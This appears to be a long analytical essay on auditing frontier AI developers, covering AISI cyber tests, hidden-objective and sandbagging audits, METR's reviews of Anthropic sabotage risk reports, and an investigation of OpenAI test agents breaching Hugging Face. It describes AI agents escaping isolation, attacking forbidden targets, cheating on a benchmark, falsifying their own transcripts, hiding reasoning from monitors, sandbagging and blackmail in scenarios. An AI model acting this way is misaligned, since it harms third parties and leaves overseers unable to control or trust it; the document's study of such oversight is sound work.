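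The test harness also affects the results here. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and AISI's software automatically replied that it should use its best judgement, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra sometimes treated this as approval. A human supervisor would presumably have said no, so the rate of attacks partly reflects the automated reply. The reply is not the only cause, because Astra still occasionally attacked forbidden targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer.

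### Looking for an objective that researchers had planted

An auditor who tests behaviour usually does not know the right answer, so it is hard to tell whether the auditor's methods work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) got around this by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking other researchers to find it.

The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. The researchers invented 52 odd preferences for these reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the language model on made-up documents that presented the preferences as real, and then trained it to exploit most of them. The model also exploited some preferences that it had only seen in the documents. Marks, Treutlein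 and colleagues took this as evidence that it had learned the general aim of scoring well with reward models rather than a list of separate habits. They also trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and did not find it.

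The successful teams searched the training data for suspicious material and tried prompts designed to draw out revealing answers. They also used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into thousands of separate patterns, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. An auditor who finds a pattern that is active during an odd answer can look up the training passages that activate it most strongly, which in this case could lead to the made-up documents about reward models.

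The exercise is good evidence that an auditor can get further with the weights and training data than with prompts alone, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill. It was also easier than a real audit in an important way, because the training data contained documents that almost described the answer. An objective that arose by accident might leave no such documents.

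Later work has been less encouraging. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), researchers at Anthropic had AI agents investigate the same model. A single agent found the planted objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that combined the findings of many agents found it in 42%. Automated audits are cheap to repeat, but at these rates, one audit that found nothing would be very weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective.

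AISI ran a similar game to evaluate ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. One group of researchers trained some of the models to underperform, and a second group tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. A model that convincingly imitated a weaker one could defeat tests based only on its answers. Training a suspect model on a correct solution often restored its full performance, but this sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

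### Models that recognise a test

A planted objective may be hard to find if the model can tell when someone is looking for it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) mentions the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of how companies can engineer results. Volkswagen's cars detected laboratory tests and reduced their emissions only during them. A language model might also come to behave differently during tests, without anyone intending it, because it has learned from a great deal of text about AI testing and may recognize a test from clues in the task.

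A test environment can contain many clues about who is running the test. In one experiment, AISI put an AI agent in a sealed environment and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still worked out AISI's name, identified a member of its staff and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

AISI called simulation awareness the main limitation of its September results. It is hard to tell whether this makes a model look better or worse than it is. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual because it expects someone to check, or worse because it has concluded that the targets are imaginary and an attack will hurt nobody. OpenAI also warns that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment results show. Reading the model's written reasoning will catch some cases, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and OpenAI says auditors need methods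 beyond reading this reasoning.

When a model succeeds at a test of ability, it matters less whether the model recognised that it was being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra may well have known that Zero Energy was an exercise, but it still got through the network. Recognition is more worrying when a model fails, because the auditor then has to decide whether the model could not do the task or did not try. More realistic tests would help, though they can be dangerous. In an earlier evaluation, AISI gave agents the same access to the open internet that a human attacker would have, and some of them acted against real people and organisations. AISI ran the Zero Energy tests without internet access.

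### Whether safety belongs to a model at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that developers and regulators expect too much of model tests. One of their examples is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. The text may be no different from ordinary marketing. The link and the sender's purpose make the email harmful, and the model may have access to neither. A developer could train the model to refuse every request of this kind, but legitimate customers would lose a useful service and attackers could write the emails in another way. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences should be outside the model, for instance in email filters.

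For discrimination in hiring, they are largely right, because much depends on the employer's cut-off and the software around the model. Vadlamani and colleagues add that people change how they use a system after its release in ways that earlier tests cannot fully anticipate.

The usual reply is that some of a model's abilities limit what any deployment can do. If a model cannot compromise a network under any conditions, then a product that relies on that model alone cannot either, whatever its maker intends. Every deployment runs the model in some harness, so none can succeed more often than the model does in its best harness. A developer who knew that this maximum success rate was close to zero could release the model without worrying much about who would use it for that kind of attack.

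An evaluator can try only some of the possible harnesses, so the best result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. An evaluator who had tried only the standard harness on ARC-AGI-3 would have put Astra's limit at about 63%, but another harness raised its score to 99.9%. A single success in a cyber range is therefore strong evidence that a model can do the task under those conditions, while a series of failures is weaker evidence that it cannot. A claim that a model is safe because it lacks an ability depends on this weaker evidence.

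Such claims can still be reasonable if the margin is wide. A model that never gets beyond step 3 of a 32-step attack, despite a generous budget and several harnesses, is unlikely to finish it for an attacker next month. A model that usually stops at step 28 might need only a better harness. Further training may also add abilities, so a developer that plans to publish the weights needs a wider margin than one that keeps them on its own servers.

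Narayanan and Kapoor want model tests to concentrate on giving early warning of what attackers may soon be able to do, and AISI's cyber ranges serve that purpose well. Such tests cannot determine whether a particular use is harmful. For example, a security firm hired to attack a company's network could use GPT-6.2 Astra to do exactly what a criminal would do with it. The difference is that the firm has the company's permission, which the model may have no way to verify.

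The NCSC's response to Zero Energy also fits their view that defences belong mainly outside the model. It advised British organisations to disconnect systems that did not need internet access and to install security updates on the rest within hours. According to Diario TI, the NCSC expects open-weight models to have the same abilities during 2027, and attackers who use those models will not face OpenAI's classifiers.

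## METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report

The danger a model poses to the company that built it depends partly on its abilities, such as whether it can take over a simulated network. It also depends on whether the model is inclined to act against the company, which of the company's systems it can reach, and whether anyone would notice. In October 2025 Anthropic published an argument covering all of these factors for its model Claude Opus 4, together with a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI agents can do on their own. METR examined Anthropic's reasoning and evidence, which concerned the company as well as the model, but ran no new tests of the model for the review.

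*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presented the exercise as practice for obligations that might later arise under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The exercise took six months and used information from hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025).

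### Anthropic's case for low risk

Anthropic (2025) defined sabotage risk as the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developer's intentions, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Harm that people cause deliberately with a model's help was out of scope. The company concluded that the sabotage risk from Opus 4 was "very low but not negligible", and relied on three claims about the model:

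- It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that require more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during complex tasks, even when told to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

The evidence for the second claim included a test called SHADE-Arena, which gives a model a harmless main task and a harmful side task that it has to complete without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. For the third claim, Anthropic relied mainly on simulated scenarios. In some extreme scenarios the model resorted to blackmail, but it nearly always openly described what it was doing.

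Anthropic also relied on its own safeguards. An automated monitor checked most of its employees' sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, after the fact. People reviewed code before it entered shared codebases. To protect the weights, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave the data centres and required two people to authorise access. It did not consider any of its monitoring measures strong on its own, but argued that modest monitoring was enough for a model that would have to act often, or do something complicated, and would probably make visible mistakes.

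To apply this reasoning, Anthropic described nine pathways by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, and rated the protection against each. Four of them show how the ratings varied:

| Pathway | Actions the model would need to take | Protection from its lack of dangerous goals | Protection from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately doing safety research badly | Frequent, simple | Strong | Weak |
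| Poisoning the training data of later models | Moderately frequent, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate |
| Copying weights to an outside server and running there | Rare, complex | Moderate | Strong |
| Leaking company secrets | Rare, simple | Moderate | Weak |

Anthropic considered leaks the least well controlled pathway, because a model with an ordinary employee's access might need only one attempt. But the company expected a leak to contribute much less to a catastrophe than the more direct pathways.

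The case also came with conditions. Anthropic would have to reconsider it if, for instance, another major AI developer began using Claude at scale, or if fewer than 25 technical staff could see what a model was doing in a sensitive setting. Opus 4.1 met the conditions, but the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not, so the case was already out of date for some of Anthropic's models when the company published it.

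### What METR received and what it could check

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a process that ran from August to October. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, a draft review by an internal team, samples from its behavioural tests, and the evidence it had used to rule out a higher level of autonomy. METR could also judge what Anthropic had removed from the public version, and it found the redactions reasonable. But the redacted information included how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor. This mattered to METR's assessment, and readers cannot check it.

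METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down thoughts about deception or other misbehaviour. Such penalties might have taught the model to leave those thoughts out, which would make a monitor that read its reasoning less useful. Anthropic first answered that there had been negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report, admitted to internal miscommunication, and said that working with METR had sped up changes in how it trained later models.

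This is the best evidence that the review was worthwhile. Someone testing the finished model might have noticed that its written reasoning was incomplete, but would have had trouble discovering that Anthropic's staff misunderstood how they had trained it. METR found the misunderstanding by asking about an assumption that several parts of the argument depended on.

METR could ask about much more than it could verify. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to check whether they would give the same ones. Anthropic posted an internal call for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but by the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers. METR could not directly verify the estimates of computing power. It considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of examples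 of misbehaving AI agents, but decided that these were too different from what the monitors were meant to detect.

### Agreeing with a conclusion and disputing the reasons

METR agreed that the risk was very low. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic's revisions and replies, the published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, none of which METR thought would change the conclusion.

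The main disagreement was about concealment. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4 could hide a bad motive only by following a strategy, and that it was not capable enough to work one out without writing it down. METR replied that the model might not need a strategy. Training could have taught it not to mention certain things, much as training teaches a model to be polite, and it could follow this habit without writing any reasoning that a monitor could read. For the same reason, METR thought the model might recognise a test without saying so, which weakened the evidence from simulated scenarios.

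METR also put less weight than Anthropic did on the exercises in which auditors had found objectives planted in a model. The planted behaviours were broad, frequent and easy to trigger, so finding them was weak evidence that Anthropic would detect rare or subtle ones.

A third significant issue was that Anthropic had rated how complicated it would be for Opus 4 to sabotage safety research or poison training data without explaining how it arrived at the ratings. METR pointed out that the difficulty depends on the company's precautions, and that without any, even current models might succeed. No test of the model alone could establish the difficulty, because the same model might easily corrupt a dataset that nobody inspects but fail to corrupt one that several people check.

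### How developers describe outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum describes three functions of third-party assessment. METR's review would count as confirmation, in which an outsider checks the developer's own work. This may involve repeating the developer's tests, reviewing their design, or conducting a "holistic review" of the reasoning from the results to a claim about safety. The other two functions are robustness, in which outsiders apply their own methods, and supplementation, in which they provide the developer with expertise or staff.

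Before OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained the larger one to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it in biology and cybersecurity. It then asked outside experts, including METR, to review its method. This was a sensible use of reviewers, since repeating the training would have been expensive, but the review was narrower than METR's review of Anthropic's report. It covered the method behind one estimate, and OpenAI's staff and internal uses of AI had little bearing on it.

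The Forum acknowledges that holistic reviews have limits. Reviewers see documents that describe how a safeguard should work, which may not be how it works in operation, and their judgement can go out of date. The Forum also explicitly excludes broader AI auditing and regulatory compliance from its account. Developers choose when to involve outsiders and how deeply, and provide only the minimum information necessary. An assessment on those terms can improve a developer's safety case, but it is a weak means of holding the developer to account, because the developer controls how much is examined.

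### A harder case in 2026

Anthropic wrote a new sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR again received the unredacted text and a draft of the internal review, and asked more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes no checklist or staff interviews like those of the previous year. METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but it was uncertain about the claim that the model could not hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, whereas in 2025 it had mostly agreed with the corresponding claims.

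Some of the doubt came from METR's own tests of how long a task each model could complete. METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not used the same checks on both. METR also recommended extending monitoring from 10% of Claude Code to nearly all of it. The 2025 report had described monitoring of a large majority of internal use, so either coverage had fallen or the two figures measured different things.

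METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about risk, but it becomes available only after release, so it could not have informed a decision about whether to release the model.

That February, version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy introduced Risk Reports, which cover several kinds of danger. The first one also included Anthropic's overall weighing of risks against benefits. METR reviewed its section on whether AI could automate research and development. Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed modest improvements to Opus 4.6's software could make it a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

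METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how little this result established. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%, so the result would have been the same whether all 16 employees had put the chance at 1% or at 45%. Five employees had first given a higher answer, and Anthropic had contacted them individually to clarify. METR's March review had stated that all five then changed their answers. When METR examined the survey more closely, it learned that one had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

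METR also objected that full automation was the wrong test. If AI systems carried out all the experiments while people only chose the direction of research, progress could still accelerate dangerously.

In its summary of the review, METR (2026) stated that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own evaluations and because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. A reader who sees only that METR agreed would miss that it thought Anthropic had not made its case. A review should report separately whether the conclusion is right and whether the developer's evidence supports it, because the outside evidence covers only one model and a company could make the same weak argument for the next.

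Anthropic could veto publication of both 2026 reviews. METR regarded the veto as a feature of a pilot and wanted companies' rights in later reviews to be limited to redacting sensitive information. It obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers risks from the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the four companies had a right to approve that report. But METR cautioned that this pilot, too, was not designed to provide robust accountability.

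### Risks that the developer did not write about

In 2025, Anthropic called the leak pathway the least well controlled, but it is not among the eight pathways in the Opus 4.6 report. There may be a good reason, since Anthropic had also considered leaks the furthest from direct catastrophic harm. METR's review lists the eight and accepts that low risk on all of them would mean low risk overall, but does not discuss the missing one. METR did notice that Anthropic had dropped the condition about other AI developers using Claude at scale, and asked for it to be restored because the argument about sabotage at those companies depended on it. A reviewer can catch an omission more easily if an earlier version exists or another part of the argument depends on what is missing.

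The developer also decides what a claim means. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people making them, but now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said that its models might significantly help people making such weapons but did not meet the new threshold. A reviewer who was asked only whether the evidence supports that statement could agree, but might have disagreed if the company had said its models did not meet the old threshold.

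The same August report shows how a safeguard can fail outside the sections a reviewer reads. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also retrospectively worsened its assessment of one category of chemical and biological risk, after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. This gap appears to be the failure in The Next Web's headline, in which contractors' conversations ran without biological filters.

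METR had not reviewed the chemical and biological sections of the February report. If it had, it might still have missed the gap, because a document can describe a filter accurately without showing that it is switched off for some traffic. A reviewer would need logs or a test of the running system to find that out. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can now demand an outside review of the Risk Reports, but The Next Web found that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

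## The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. The outside researchers who investigated the breach received more than a thousand detailed records of the agents' actions. A review of a developer's documents does not provide this kind of evidence.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into software through a specified weakness. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet, but they got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers, took login credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of this to an internal research model that it had trained to be persistent and never intended to release.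 GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, played a smaller part, with its cyber classifiers switched off for the test.

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. The following day, a week after the attack had ended, OpenAI staff found evidence that their own agents were responsible.

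### What the agents were after

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. Their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on this improvised message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

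According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find records there that would show how an automated scorer worked. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer would fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. But OpenAI was not running any such check, so an agent could have submitted the secret text that each task asked it to capture and passed. Many news reports described the attack as an attempt to steal the benchmark's answers, but the agents had worked out how to generate that text within hours of starting the board.

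OpenAI's report, published on the same day, still describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. The two accounts are partly compatible, since *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators, lists getting solutions to particular tasks among the agents' less common motives. But the difference matters for prevention, because a developer who thought the agents wanted answers might hide the answers better, which would have done little to stop this breach.

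The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One agent noted this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did so.

### Who investigated, and on what terms

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate.

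The investigators' agreement with OpenAI limited them to seven questions about the agents' behaviour and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. They could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the company's planned fixes were adequate. An auditor of the company would ask most of these questions. OpenAI answers some of them in its own report, which METR did not see before publication and had no mandate to check.

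The dates also mattered. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI said its next model, Astra, was not involved in the breach. But on 19 July, six days after METR's period ended, agents running a different model from the same family found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems.

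OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. METR could state whether a redaction had removed something important, and it reported that none had, except where noted. This gives readers some protection against selective editing. METR also acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. Investigators who depend on voluntary invitations have a reason to be tactful even without being asked. As Platformer points out, OpenAI was not required to make this much detail public.

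Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the exact prompt given to the agents. But METR confirmed that the instructions told the agents to use only the specified weakness, so a missing rule does not explain the cheating.

### Checking whether the records were complete

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, each recording the actions and written reasoning of one agent. Its staff had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, METR took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the transcript each one came from. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

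For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. METR sampled another 100 messages. This time it traced 93 of them to the exact actions that had produced them, and believed it had identified the agent behind six more.

The fuller set also changed the findings. METR learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records, making a transcript appear to show one command while the agent ran another. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the examples were small, obvious tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to spot. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different logs, but METR found the false entries in transcripts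 that OpenAI had given it as evidence.

### Using an AI model to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and it produced over a thousand pages of analysis. They caught several mistakes, including a draft chart that left out a large amount of data, and expected they had missed others.

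Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR had another Sol agent look at the case, the second agent suggested the first summary might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

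Sol was one of the two models under investigation. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied in its analysis, but could not rule this out. Using another company's model would have reduced the conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process confidential records. METR argues that the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI. This is convincing given that the investigation had three people and six days, but it is a less convincing reason to give the next investigation the same resources.

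The investigators could not run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the most informative experiments, such as giving the same model only solvable tasks, or no means of communicating, and counting how often it still tried to break out. METR instead had to infer causes largely from what the agents had written.

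### Which audit might have given a warning

An audit of a product built on OpenAI's models would have missed the danger, because the breach happened in an internal test and the main model was not in any product. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks off-limits infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, adding the software and instructions from Codex, its coding product, could reduce the rate to less than 1% of the rate without them. If that result holds up, an audit of the product might even have been reassuring, because it could have shown so little of the problem that existed inside the company.

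A capability evaluation of a single agent could have revealed part of it. On 8 May, during training, an agent that could not complete its task tried to get around its restrictions without help from other agents. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the message board when they had more time to reason. An evaluator who gave one agent an impossible task and a large reasoning budget might therefore have seen the agent probe its surroundings.

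But that evaluator would not have seen hundreds of agents dividing up the work. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer, which could not happen in a test with one agent. The evaluator would also have had to choose the right model, and pre-release tests focus on models that a developer plans to release.

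A review of the company's controls would have had the best chance, judging by what OpenAI's staff already knew:

| Date in 2026 | Event at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to agents in an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
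| 5 July | After an outage, responders find signs that someone has gained administrator control of an internal system, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |

Responders had identified the message board in June, but OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of incident response were unaware of it and its significance in early July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed, and failed to act on, several warning signs during this period. In June, a reviewer could have asked who could stop a test, what would make them stop it, and how one team's observations reached another. The reviewer could also have learned that OpenAI had focused its monitoring of agents' written reasoning on employees' coding work and paid less attention to research tests. The reviewer could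 have done both without knowing about the software flaws that the agents later used.

METR had assessed OpenAI as a company a few months earlier, in its pilot on the internal use of AI at four developers. According to URIBurner's summary of that assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, the main finding was that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", though not ones that could robustly withstand efforts to shut them down. In a rogue deployment, agents run without the company's permission or control.

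This was a reasonable warning about the general kind of danger. But METR carried out the assessment in February and March, before the behaviour that OpenAI traces to May, so nobody could have known from its report to stop a test in June. A reviewer would have had to return to the company or already be working inside it, and would have needed a way to get the run stopped.

### Faults outside the developer

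OpenAI controlled the isolation of its agents, the monitoring and the decision to resume testing, but other organisations also contributed to what happened. ExploitGym's creators did not plan to include impossible tasks, but they estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

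The agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in software from another company, JFrog, and weaknesses in Hugging Face's servers. They used credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and worked partly from an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company. An auditor of OpenAI could ask why the company trusted JFrog's software or ran a benchmark with so many impossible tasks, but would have no access to Hugging Face's servers or the Modal customer's application.

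Other developers have had similar problems. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has reported that agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR's pilot, which also covered Google and Meta, documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, and METR mentions reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards. These reports make it less likely that the behaviour came from something peculiar to OpenAI's training, though several developers could have made the same mistake.

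Outside organisations run some of the tests that go wrong. Dubach reports that OpenAI described incidents involving AISI and the evaluation firm Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face breach. When an outside organisation runs a cyber test, the developer supplies the model, but the organisation may design the simulated network, write the rules and control the connection to the internet. If the organisation connects the exercise to real computers by mistake, an auditor could inspect all of the developer's systems and find nothing wrong. The developer would still be responsible for how its model behaved, such as whether it stopped after finding signs that a target was real.

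A contractor may also test models for several developers. A fault in its environment could then cause an incident at each developer, and separate audits of the developers might never identify the common cause. Even an audit of a whole company is too narrow for this kind of failure. An auditor would do better to follow a single test from the people who wrote the tasks, through the contractor, to the developer's staff who receive the alerts. The auditor would need access to several organisations, and each might blame another. This approach would also leave out the developer's other internal uses of AI, so it would have to supplement a company audit.

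Existing classifications of incidents are based more on what the agent did than on who set up the test. METR (2026) rates incidents on overreach, which is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and deceptiveness, which is what it did to avoid detection. These ratings are useful for comparing models, but an agent could receive the same ratings whether the developer or a contractor made the mistake that let it out of the test environment.

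### Learning from a single incident

The warning signs of May and June are easier to recognise for someone who knows what happened in July. OpenAI has since searched records of millions of model runs for similar behaviour, which suggests how much other material surrounded the signs at the time. A reviewer in June might have seen the message board and considered it a curiosity, as some of OpenAI's staff apparently did.

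OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, had it been running in July, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the claim has a similar weakness, because OpenAI expanded the system after learning what to look for. An alert also isn't enough, since the people who received the one on 27 June let the test continue. A more relevant change is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. How well this rule works will depend partly on the number of false alarms, because a team that frequently pauses harmless experiments will be under pressure to relax it.

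METR's figures also come from a selected group. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and METR's main set of transcripts covered only those that interacted with the message board. If there were 20,000 agents, about 6% used the board and 3.5% joined the attack. METR found that over 90% of the board's established users took part, but these agents had already spent hours in a group devoted largely to cheating. METR could not compare them with the agents that never found the board or that found it and left no trace.

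Nobody can yet calculate how often such failures happen. That would require knowing how many comparable tests developers have run, since forty incidents in a thousand tests would be a much higher rate than forty in a million. A company that monitors its agents closely will also find more incidents than one that does not. METR has proposed that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers conducting or reviewing the investigations. A log that also counted the tests would at least provide a rate for each company.

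Even then, some incidents would be missing. OpenAI linked its 19 July alert to the breach partly because Hugging Face had already detected an intruder and could match the stolen credentials. If the agents had chosen a company with weaker monitoring, OpenAI might have recorded only a problem in its own research systems.

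## Auditing the whole company

In January 2026, six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors proposed audits that would cover a developer's unreleased models and internal tests as well as its products. Their paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, calls for independent auditors to use confidential information to verify what the most advanced AI developers claim about safety and security, and to judge the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. An auditor could still concentrate on one model or procedure, but would have to explain how the findings relate to the whole company. The three-level scheme of 2023 also included an audit of the developer, but kept it separate from the audits of models and applications. *Frontier AI Auditing* instead calls for a lead auditor to combine all the evidence into one assessment of the company's risk.

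### Right about a part, wrong about the company

The proposal is meant to prevent abstraction errors, in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about a whole company from a correct finding about one part of it. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen.

Portfolio blindness means examining a company's most visible system and treating it as typical of the rest. A developer has many models at once, including research models, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who looked only at OpenAI's products in June 2026 would have missed the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

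Configuration drift occurs when the software around a model changes after the audit, even though the weights stay the same. Suppose an auditor finds that a filter blocks 99 of every 100 harmful requests. The developer then loosens the filter because it annoys legitimate customers, and it blocks only 90 of every 100. Ten times as many harmful requests get through, but the audit report still gives the old figure. Adding a tool or sending some users' requests to a different model can also make the audit's findings out of date.

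Parts that are safe on their own can also be dangerous in combination. A model might refuse to write a program for breaking into a company's network but agree, in three separate conversations, to write a program that lists the machines on a network, one that tests passwords and one that copies files. A network administrator could have a good reason to ask for any of these. Judging the whole by its parts can also make a company look worse than it is, because a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk if strong controls are in place.

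A well-protected product does not show that the company protects its model weights equally well. A developer may require customers to log in, limit their requests and watch for abuse, but leave the servers that store the weights poorly defended. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any of the product's safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

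These are good reasons not to infer a company's overall risk from one component, but they give weaker support for preferring a company-level conclusion for every purpose, because that conclusion also leaves out detail. A favourable judgement on a developer's procedures could obscure one badly configured filter, and a hospital buying a particular product needs findings about that product.

### Models, computers and decisions

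The auditor would examine three areas of a company. The first is its models and systems, including filters, instructions and the security software that protects them. The second is how much computing hardware the company has, how well it protects that hardware, and what it uses the hardware for. The third is governance, which includes who decides to release a model, how staff respond to incidents, and whether the company tends to cut corners.

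A safety auditor might count a company's chips because large training runs use a great deal of hardware. Suppose the chips could do 100 units of work in a quarter, and the company's records show 60 units for training and 30 for serving customers. The other ten might be idle time, poor bookkeeping or a model that nobody has told the auditor about. The count cannot show which explanation is right, but it gives the auditor a reason to ask. Accurate accounting of this kind is technically difficult, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to take companies' figures largely on trust in less demanding audits.

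Governance evidence helps an auditor decide how much to trust the rest of the evidence. If the person who wrote a safety report would have lost a bonus by delaying the release, the auditor has reason to check the report more closely.

Through these lenses, the auditor would look for four kinds of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, weapons development and fraud
- unintended behaviour, from deleting a user's files to escaping human control
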